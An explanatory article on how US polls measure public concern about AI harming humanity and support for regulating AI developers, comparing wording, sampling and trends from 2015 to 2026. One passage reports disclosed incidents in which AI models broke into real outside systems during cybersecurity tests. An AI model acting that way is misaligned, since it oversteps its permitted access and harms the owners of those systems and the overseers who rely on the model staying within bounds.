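# Public opinion on regulating AI and on the fear that AI research could harm people

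## What an opinion poll on AI measures

Since 2015, pollsters have asked people whether they fear that the artificial intelligence (AI) that researchers are developing could harm or even end humanity. They have also asked whether people want governments to regulate AI developers, meaning the companies and research groups that build AI models. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults both questions in September 2026. According to its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

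Six months earlier, the polling firm YouGov had asked Americans a similar question about survival and found much less alarm. In *AI* (2026), 45% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would bring about the end of the human race. Some people may have changed their minds between April and September, but YouGov also recruited its respondents differently, described a different danger and let people answer that they were not sure. It helps to know how a poll arrives at a percentage before reading either figure as the state of public opinion.

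### How the polling grew, and who pays for it

In 2015, Monmouth University in New Jersey ran one of the earliest national polls on AI and found that 44% of Americans were worried that it could threaten humanity's survival. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, the share had risen to 55%, according to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, surveyed 2,000 Americans and found 41% in favour of developing AI and 22% against. Polls multiplied after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. AI Impacts' running list, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), included 45 surveys by January 2024, only about ten of them from before 2023.

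*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a GovAI report by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (January 2025), is the fullest review of this work. It draws on AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions that researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere collected from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Most of those studies aim to describe American adults as a whole. The database is also slanted towards academic publications, which supplied 92% of the 189 public opinion surveys that the review analysed, so its statistics describe university research better than they describe the polls in the news.

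Few organisations have asked the same question about AI year after year. Our World in Data, a statistics site, calls long-run comparable data on AI opinion rare, and Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) urged governments and research institutions to pay for regular tracking in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. One useful American series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, or the reverse. The share "more concerned than excited" was 38% in December 2022 and 52% the following summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

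Universities, news media, advocacy groups and industry provide most of the money for polls. The universities include Quinnipiac, Monmouth and the University of Pennsylvania. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two rounds of questions put to American adults that year. The Associated Press shares a polling centre, AP-NORC, with the research institution NORC at the University of Chicago, and Fox News hires one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its polls together. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution, commissions frequent polls of voters. Consultancies such as Deloitte also publish surveys. Sponsors choose the questions and often decide whether to release the answers, which is why AI Impacts flags several of the groups on its list as possibly having an agenda.

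### Who answers

Pollsters question a sample of people and use the answers to estimate the views of a larger population. That population is all adults for AP-NORC, adult citizens for YouGov, registered voters for Fox News, and likely voters for AIPI. A sample of likely voters leaves out many people who will be affected by AI but do not vote.

AP-NORC uses a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited at random. As AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) explains for a poll of July 2026, NORC draws households at random from a list covering about 97% of the American household population, then approaches them by mail, email, telephone and in person, so nobody can volunteer. For that poll 1,165 panel members answered, 53 of them by telephone. The telephone option brings in some people who would not fill in a web form. Most of those selected did not take part. About 25% of the households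 approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a response rate of 7.4%.

YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. AIPI also buys its samples from web panels. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in two days in June for *AI Toplines* (2026), and that speed is a large part of the panels' appeal.

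Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers so that the sample's makeup matches the population's. If women make up 51% of the population but 60% of a sample, the pollster counts each woman as 51/60, or 0.85, of a person and each man as 49/40, or about 1.23. In practice the adjustment covers many traits at once, such as age, race, education and past vote. In YouGov's April poll, the answers of the most heavily weighted person counted almost a hundred times as much as those of the least heavily weighted.

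Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who sign up for web surveys may well be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and schooling, which could considerably affect their answers about AI. The probability panel has the same problem because some people decline to take part, but unlike the volunteers' panel, it starts from a random draw. Academic researchers have often done less than either panel. Among the 112 AI SHARE studies whose method Dreksler and colleagues report, 18% used probability samples, 39% made some effort to make their samples more representative, and 43% recruited people online without any adjustment.

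### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling is likely to move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 1,000 respondents split evenly, *p* is 0.5. The fraction under the root is 0.25/1,000, its square root is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples from the same population, about 95 in 100 would fall within 3 points of the true figure. An even split gives the largest margin; when *p* is 0.1, the margin is just under 2 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many respondents.

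Published margins of error are usually wider than the formula gives, because unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The formula gives 3.0 points for YouGov's 1,099 respondents, but YouGov reports 3.8. A standard approximation accounts for the difference by multiplying the variance by the design effect, which is one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation. Here the design effect is 1 + 0.809², or 1.65, so the poll has about as much chance error as an equally weighted sample of 660 people.

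Margins of error are wider still for subgroups. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was 3.7 points for the full sample and 8.2 for political independents. The margin is also wider for a change between two polls. If each poll uses a simple random sample of 1,000 and finds a nearly even split, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change of more than roughly 4.4 points.

These calculations all assume random selection. For an opt-in panel, the margin of error is accurate only to the extent that weighting has made the volunteers resemble everybody else, and no formula can check that. The margin also doesn't cover the effects of question wording. Fox News warns that wording and order can influence its results, and AP-NORC warns of other, unmeasured errors. The 28-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

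### The parts of a question

A poll's exact questions are in its topline, the published list of questions and overall results. The YouGov item, for example, asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

This question did not define AI, so respondents had to use their own idea of it. One person might picture a chatbot while another pictured a machine from a film. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) opened one of its March questions by describing AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", and its examples included making text and images. That description gives everyone the same definition, but it also leads them to think of today's tools.

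Some questions begin with a preamble that sets the scene or supplies arguments. YouGov used none here. Before asking whether AI will bring more jobs or fewer, Pew tells people to think about the United States over the next 20 years. Without that instruction, they would choose the period themselves.

Small differences in a question's wording can affect the answers. YouGov wrote that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a weaker claim and so easier to worry about.

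The answer options matter as much. YouGov offered four levels of concern and "not sure", which 18% chose. Excluding them raises the concerned share from 45% to about 54%. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2% gave no answer. The order of the options can also matter, so Pew shows "more jobs" first to some respondents and "fewer jobs" first to others.

Finally, earlier questions can change later answers, which is known as an order effect. YouGov's question was the last of the 30 it published. Before it, respondents had rated their concern about a list of harms that included deepfakes, surveillance and dangerous weapons, and had considered whether AI might become conscious and whether to trust it with deadly force. The list might have put people in a fearful mood, or it might have made extinction seem remote next to deepfakes. Finding out which would take an experiment that randomly gives respondents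 different versions of the questionnaire.

### Concern, likelihood, support and salience

Pollsters use different questions to measure four things that headline writers often conflate. *Concern* is how worried respondents say they are about an outcome, whatever its likelihood. *Perceived likelihood* is how probable they think the outcome is. *Support* is whether they favour a policy, and *salience* is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues.

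Concern is the least precise of these measures, because people who agree about the danger can give opposite answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may answer "very concerned" because the loss would be total, while someone with the same estimate may answer "not very concerned" because they took the question to be about the odds.

A likelihood question avoids that ambiguity but needs a time limit. In an April 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Some pollsters ask for a ranking instead. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three causes of human extinction as the most likely; 16% included robots or AI and 55% nuclear war. A person could think every cause on the list improbable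 and still choose three, so the 16% is not the share who expect AI to end humanity.

People can think that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe without ranking it among their most important issues. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely ranked two other issues higher. The title's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter whose top issues are rent and medical bills can also care about AI.

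Support for regulation can differ from all of these. In YouGov's April poll, 75% wanted AI more regulated, while 45% were concerned about extinction. Many of those who wanted more regulation presumably had other harms in mind, and 81% of those asked about deepfakes were concerned about them.

### Answers without opinions

Some answers do not reflect an opinion at all. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or to save effort. It affects agree-or-disagree questions, which are common in polls on AI. In 2018, for instance, GovAI asked Americans whether AI "is a technology that requires careful management", and 83% agreed. Most of them no doubt meant it, but the format inflates agreement by an unknown amount, and few people would oppose careful management of any technology.

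Pollsters can partly correct for respondents who tend to agree with any statement by including statements both for and against AI. In a King's College London (2026) survey of 2,000 people in Britain, 48% agreed that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity. Respondents who tend to agree raise both figures, so they cannot alone explain a majority agreeing with unfavourable statements if few people agree with the favourable ones. Asking people to choose between two stated positions avoids the problem altogether.

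Non-attitudes are answers people make up on the spot because they had no opinion before the interviewer asked. The classic study is by the American political scientist Philip Converse, who in the 1960s compared interviews with the same people from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues they changed sides so often, and with so little pattern, that he concluded many had no real view and were answering more or less at random.

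AI may be an issue on which many people answer poll questions without having formed an opinion. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 40% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all. The risk is greater when the question is more technical. In April 2026 YouGov asked about preemption, a federal law that would stop the states from regulating AI themselves, and 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. Only 11% were unsure whether AI should be more or less regulated. If the preemption question had not offered "not sure" as an answer, some of that 30% would have chosen a side on a policy they had perhaps never heard of.

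Pew's steady figures since 2023 are weaker evidence that people have settled views on AI than they seem. A percentage can stay the same while many people switch sides, because random changes of mind cancel out in the total. Converse could see such switching only because he had each person's answers from several years.

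## Concern that AI could harm humanity

A national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026 found one of the highest levels of concern of any American poll on AI. Of the adults surveyed, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, 11% were not concerned at all, and about 2% gave no answer.

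Quinnipiac University's pollsters worked on the poll with the university's School of Computing and Engineering and its School of Business. The poll uses live interviewers, who record an answer outside the listed options only if the respondent volunteers it. That may nudge some undecided people into choosing a level of concern. Respondents could still give no opinion, and 13% did so when asked whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Far fewer gave no opinion on the question about human survival.

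On that question about daily life, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Since the 73% who were concerned about human survival and the 34% add up to 107%, at least 7% of adults must have been in both groups. The overlap is probably much larger. The two views are compatible, because someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still worry about what later systems could do.

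### Monmouth's question in 2015 and 2023

Quinnipiac's survival question covers a single month. The oldest American series consists of two Monmouth University polls, from April 2015 and January 2023. Both times, Monmouth asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%.

The full results in Monmouth University (2023) show that "very worried" rose from 16% to 25% and "not at all worried" fell from 27% to 16%, while the two middle answers hardly changed. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise. Monmouth interviewed 805 people by telephone in 2023 and reported a margin of error of 5.7 points, which accounts for weighting. If weighting reduced the precision of the 2015 poll of 1,005 people by as much, its margin was about 5.1 points, and sampling error would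 seldom produce a difference of more than about 7.6 points between the two polls.

General pessimism about AI barely changed between 2015 and 2023. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good to society went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. In 1987, when another firm asked the question about society, 39% expected more harm than good. Worry that AI threatens human existence did grow between 2015 and 2023, so a question about general harm is a poor substitute for one about survival.

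News coverage may have made Americans more worried about AI. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% in 2015 to 35% in 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. But in the 2023 poll, people who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, so if coverage did increase worry, it did not do so simply by frightening the people who followed it most closely.

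Monmouth closed its polling institute in 2025, and the series has no third reading.

### YouGov's question since 2023

YouGov has asked its question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" more often than Monmouth has asked its own. YouGov first asked it in an April 2023 poll of 20,810 American adults, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The result was 46%. After critics suggested that earlier questions in the poll might have frightened people, YouGov ran another poll with different questions before this one and got the same result.

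The later figures come from YouGov (2023, 2025, 2026) and from a report of YouGov's results by the marketing publisher MarketingProfs.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by about 10 points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, and then rose again. Most of the later polls had between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents. When two polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, chance seldom produces a difference of more than about 5.7 points. The fall to 36% is well outside that range, and so is the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in April 2026. The jump between March and June 2025 is barely outside it, and the last 2 points of the rise could easily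 be due to chance.

Concern rose steeply between March 2025 and April 2026, but this only returned it to its April 2023 level. The share who were "very concerned" was also about the same in April 2026, at 18%, as three years earlier. YouGov did not ask respondents why they answered as they did, so it is unclear whether the open letter affected the first reading or whether concern later dipped because people got used to chatbots.

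The poll of 20,810 people covered all adults, while several later polls covered only adult citizens, and the questions asked before this one varied from poll to poll. These differences are unlikely to explain a 10-point swing, since the two April 2023 polls agreed despite differing in such ways.

### Where AI ranks among threats

Unlike either series, YouGov's second poll of April 2023 shows whether people worry about AI more than about other dangers. Its 1,000 respondents considered nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, they said how likely it was to end humanity, and those who did not call this impossible then said how concerned they were.

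AI ranked fifth of nine threats, with 46% of respondents at least somewhat concerned about it. Nuclear weapons and world war ranked highest, at 66% each, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%).

One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine threats, including aliens. They make up roughly a fifth of the 46% who were concerned about AI. We can learn little from their answers about AI in particular, since they would probably have been concerned about another threat too.

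Merely naming a cause also seems to raise concern. When YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, before listing any causes, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 66% were then concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Strictly speaking, these answers are inconsistent, because nuclear war is one way the human race could end. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is treating a detailed story as more likely than the broader event that includes it. The same thing may have happened in 2026, when 41% were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, compared with the 45% who had been concerned about AI, though that gap is small enough to be chance. Some of the people whom pollsters count as concerned had presumably not been thinking about extinction until someone suggested a way it could happen.

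In YouGov's poll of April 2026, fewer people were concerned about AI causing human extinction than about any of fifteen other harms it might do. Each respondent rated a random ten of the fifteen before answering the question about extinction. The least common concern among the fifteen was that AI would reinforce societal biases, which worried 65% of those who rated it, 20 points more than extinction did. Some 16% were not concerned at all about extinction, compared with at most 6% for any of the fifteen. Extinction was still a more common concern than personal job security, as 36% of employed respondents were concerned about losing their job, or having their hours or salary cut, because of AI.

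### How likely people think it is

People can be concerned about a threat they think improbable, or expect one without being concerned. Of the nine threats in the 2023 poll, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably many of those who were unconcerned believe in a divine plan and see no reason to fear it. For AI, 44% thought it likely and 46% were concerned, but these were not necessarily the same people.

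The YouGov question behind the 44% figure set no time limit. In the same poll, 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. Some of those who called extinction by AI likely may therefore have been thinking of the very distant future.

The research group Rethink Priorities ran its own poll later the same month. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, thought YouGov's word "concerned" was ambiguous because it could refer to anxiety or to how probable or bad respondents thought the outcome was. They therefore asked about worry and probability separately, and asked how likely the outcome was by specific dates.

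An estimated 9% of American adults thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely". Far more adults, 67%, thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually be more intelligent than people. Most of this group evidently did not expect AI to wipe out humanity within 50 years.

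Elsey and Moss also asked which of five causes was the most likely to lead to human extinction. About 42% chose nuclear war, climate change came second, 8% chose a pandemic, and AI came last with 4%, behind an asteroid impact. YouGov (2025) let respondents pick up to three causes, and fewer picked robots or AI (16%) than climate change (34%) or a pandemic (26%). The 4% and 16% can't be used to measure how fear of AI changed over the two years between the polls, because many people who would never put AI first might put it third.

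These likelihood figures are based on 2,444 volunteers whom Rethink Priorities (2023) recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. The group then statistically modeled how answers varied between kinds of people and used the model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. Like ordinary weighting, this method cannot correct for volunteers who think differently about technology from other people of the same age and schooling.

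Respondents might also have hidden their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check, Elsey and Moss asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who held that view themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents understated their own belief, or equally that they overestimated everyone else's, and Elsey and Moss could not tell which.

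In a mid-2026 poll for *The Argument*, 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Comparing this with YouGov's 44% from 2023 does not show that belief in extinction fell, because the two polls asked different questions and YouGov surveyed adult citizens rather than registered voters.

### Worry in daily life

In a Rethink Priorities survey, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. Because the question covered every kind of harm, including job losses and deepfakes, the share who regularly worried about extinction was presumably even smaller.

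In the same poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry about it, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. The authors suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity. They also noted that they had no figures on how much people worried about other issues, so the 72% of Americans who worried little about AI might have said the same about nuclear war.

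The poll dates from April 2023, and daily worry may well have grown since. But more recent evidence also suggests that concern about AI is often mild. In April 2026 YouGov let people choose as many words as they liked to describe how they felt about advances in AI. More than half chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", while 23% chose "scared".

Newspaper headlines tend to blur the distinction between judging how likely AI is to cause harm and being afraid of it. In mid-September 2026, three news stories published within three days of each other seem to have described the same poll results on whether AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people as afraid.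 Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributed the findings to a poll by the news organisation Politico.

### How 73% and 4% can both be right

The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Rethink Priorities' 4% is partly due to timing, since the two polls are more than three years apart, but results from 2023 alone varied by a similar amount. The table below lists American results from that year in order. The top row is from a Reuters poll of 4,415 adults, as reported in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*.

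| What respondents said in 2023 | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses risks to humanity | 61% | Reuters |
| Worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 55% | Monmouth |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Think it at least somewhat likely that AI will do so, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry a fair amount or more about AI in daily life | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
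| Think extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Think it at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Name AI as the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

Some of these statements require much stronger beliefs than others. The top row includes anyone who thinks AI carries some risk for humanity, whether that means extinction or mass unemployment. The bottom row includes only people who think AI is more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic or an asteroid. A person can consistently be very concerned about AI but think nuclear war is a more likely cause of extinction, and would correctly be counted in the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll but not in the 4% in Rethink Priorities'.

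The format of the bottom question also limits how large AI's share can be. Respondents could choose only one cause, so the five shares had to add up to 100%. Because 42% chose nuclear war, AI could have received a majority only if almost everyone else had chosen it. Questions about concern have no such limit, and in YouGov's list four causes of extinction each concerned more than half the respondents.

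Whether "most" Americans were worried in 2023 depended on details of wording and method. A majority were worried in Monmouth's poll, which asked about the possibility that AI "could eventually pose a threat", but only a minority were in YouGov's, which asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end" of humanity. As with Quinnipiac's wording, the weaker claim is easier to worry about. But the gap is a modest 9 points, and the pollsters used different methods. Monmouth interviewed a random sample by telephone, while YouGov surveyed volunteers online and let them answer "not sure". In YouGov's November 2023 poll, the concerned share was 43% of all respondents, but about 48% of those who chose a level of concern.

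In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% thought so within 10 years. The difference comes from the time limit, which was the only thing that changed. The gap between that 22% and YouGov's 44% probably has more than one cause. Rethink Priorities set a time limit, and it also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which would have attracted some of the people who told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely".

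Polls from 2026 show the same pattern at a higher level. In September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In April, 45% were concerned that it would cause the end of the human race, and in early summer, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. The September poll suggests that most Americans are concerned about a threat to humanity from AI, but none of these polls shows that most expect AI to end humanity.

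### Whether concern rose in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to its September report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Quinnipiac's release mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" (agents are AI systems that act on their own). In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

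These polls can't show whether the incidents frightened the public, because neither Quinnipiac nor CBS has results for the same question from before the summer. YouGov's April poll found 45%, but it asked a different question, so the gap between that and Quinnipiac's 73% could reflect the wording as well as any change in opinion.

Four American pollsters have each repeated a question about AI in the same words over the past few years. All of these questions except YouGov's are about the effects of AI in general.

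| Question | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

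Concern about AI rose between 2025 and 2026. The share of people who thought AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026), and the share who thought it does more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities also rose in the Quinnipiac poll, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

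Gallup's and YouGov's series show the same dip, and by 2026 both had only returned to about their 2023 levels. Quinnipiac first asked its question about daily life in the spring of 2025, when both were near their low point, so part of its 11-point rise may also be a recovery. Some of the rise also came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 8 points, from about 54% to 62%.

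Pew Research Center (2026) found no comparable dip or recovery. The share of respondents who say they are "more concerned than excited" has barely changed since the summer of 2023. Respondents can also choose "equally concerned and excited", which 37% did in June 2026. People who become more worried but still find AI exciting may keep choosing that answer, so Pew's question could miss a change that shows up in answers to other questions.

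Most of this rise had happened before the summer. YouGov's 45% dates from the beginning of April 2026, Quinnipiac's 55% from March and Pew's 52% from June, while Anthropic made its first disclosure at the end of July. The only complete before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac's question about daily life, where the share expecting more harm than good was almost unchanged, at 55% in March and 53% in September. This alone doesn't settle whether the disclosures increased fear for humanity, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers might well make people fear for humanity without changing what they expect from AI at home or at work. Monmouth's two polls show that such opinions can move separately.

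YouGov's question about the human race would be a better test, and the firm has asked Americans it again. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, 44% were concerned, almost unchanged from 45% in 2023. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by nearly 5 points, provided that nobody else became less concerned.

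That suggests that more Americans fear extinction by AI than in 2023, but it doesn't suggest that the incidents are the reason. The comparison covers three years, and liberals may have grown more worried at any point in that period. People in the AI industry also issued public warnings that summer, which reached the same audience in the same weeks. Other YouGov articles from that September point towards growing unease, including *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and, for Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both cover worries about AI in general, not just human extinction.

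On the evidence so far, American concern about AI was higher in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier, and fear of extinction had returned to roughly its April 2023 level. It probably rose further among liberals at some point, but no pollster has separated the effect of the summer's break-ins from that of other events at the time. Quinnipiac could come closest by repeating its survival question in the same words, which would let it compare responses from the height of the alarm with those from a quieter month.

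## Who people think would do the harm: scientists, companies, users or the software

Most poll questions mention only the technology, not who makes it or who could be harmed. Monmouth asked about machines with AI, and YouGov, Pew and Gallup ask about AI, so respondents decide for themselves who or what would be to blame. Few polls mention scientists or researchers, and no major pollster appears to have asked the public whether "scientists are developing software that could harm people", in those or similar words.

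People who tell a pollster that AI worries them could have at least four different fears. They may think that software will act on its own, against everybody's wishes. They may think that criminals or governments will instruct it to do harm. They may expect companies to release products recklessly for profit. Or they may believe that researchers won't be able to control what they are building. A person can have all four fears, but who or what they blame is different for each one.

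### Misuse and software acting alone

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Of those asked, 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. More people did put misuse first, and the 19-point lead is too large to be due to chance. But the question doesn't measure how much more worried they were, because someone who was terrified of both and leaned slightly towards misuse counts the same as someone who thought rogue software was a fantasy.

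At least 40% of adults, more than half of those concerned about human survival, were concerned about it without being more worried about agents. This holds even if all of the 33% who were more worried about agents were among the 73% concerned about survival. Some of the others presumably imagined a person using AI to make a weapon. High concern about survival is therefore a poor guide to how many people expect machines to turn against humans, although most Americans in CBS News' September poll did worry about AI acting alone.

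In the Quinnipiac poll, "humans" could mean anyone from a teenager making deepfakes to an army. It arguably includes AI companies too, so the 52% figure doesn't measure how many people blame users rather than developers.

Many Americans would also hold the software itself responsible. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reported a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. About 65% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, while 11% disagreed. It is less clear what respondents meant, since a program cannot pay damages or go to prison. Some may have been thinking of the company behind it. Opinion was more divided on whether these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", with 42% agreeing and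 33% disagreeing.

### Scientists who work on AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) has the clearest questions about the people who make AI. In February 2024 the centre asked 1,555 members of a probability panel how much they trusted "scientists working on artificial intelligence" to serve the interests of people like them. Of these, 24% said not at all, 30% a little, 34% a moderate amount, and 12% a lot or a great deal.

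Fifty-four percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI scientists, compared with 28% for scientists in general. Of the nine groups in the published results, only business leaders were distrusted by more people, at 63%. Distrust of journalists (48%) and religious leaders (50%) was slightly lower than distrust of AI scientists.

Naming scientists' field does not by itself lower trust this far. Climate scientists work in one of the most politically divided fields in America, and 34% of respondents had little or no trust in them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) covers another contested field. In February 2026, 31% had little or no trust in vaccine scientists, almost the same as the 30% for scientists in general.

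In the 2024 survey, the centre also had half of the panel rate statements about scientists working on AI and the other half rate the same statements about scientists in general.

| Share who agreed, February 2024 | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Their science creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones | 59% | 35% |
| They will cut corners if that is what it takes to win grants and get published | 43% | 40% |
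| They feel superior to others | 35% | 39% |
| They are competent | 49% | 68% |
| They are trustworthy | 28% | 55% |
| They share my values | 15% | 33% |
| Their findings have benefited the country | 41% | 64% |

With about 780 people in each half and the weighting that Annenberg reports, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 points. The gaps on cutting corners and arrogance were within that range, so the public made no clear distinction between AI scientists and other scientists on those traits. The 24-point gap on unintended consequences is far larger. A tendency to agree with statements cannot explain it either, because both halves answered in the same agree-or-disagree format.

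This is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring the fear that researchers are building something they cannot control, but it is not a close match. "Unintended consequences" could just as easily mean lost jobs or a flood of fake pictures.

Annenberg repeated the ratings in February 2025. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, scored 13 such statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. AI scientists' average rating did not change significantly in a year when many more people were using AI. Walter and colleagues concluded that the expectation of unintended consequences drove the difference between AI and other science. AI scientists scored lowest on that item in both years, with 2.33 in 2025 against 2.85 for science in general. But the gap on trustworthiness was slightly larger in 2025, at 2.97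 against 3.56, so unintended consequences explain only part of the public's less favourable view of AI scientists.

Dislike explains only part of the low trust in AI scientists. In 2024, 45% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, and only 27% disagreed. For scientists in general, 30% took the middle option. Many respondents probably answered neutrally because they had no clear idea of who AI scientists are.

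Trust may have been higher in the past, but the evidence is weak. In GovAI's 2018 survey, which YouGov carried out, 50% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the US military, at 49%, were the most trusted organisations listed, and Facebook was the least trusted. In Annenberg's survey, 46% trusted AI scientists at least a moderate amount, which is close to the 2018 figure, and 54% had little or no trust in them. The two questions also cover different groups, because "scientists working on artificial intelligence" includes scientists who work for companies.

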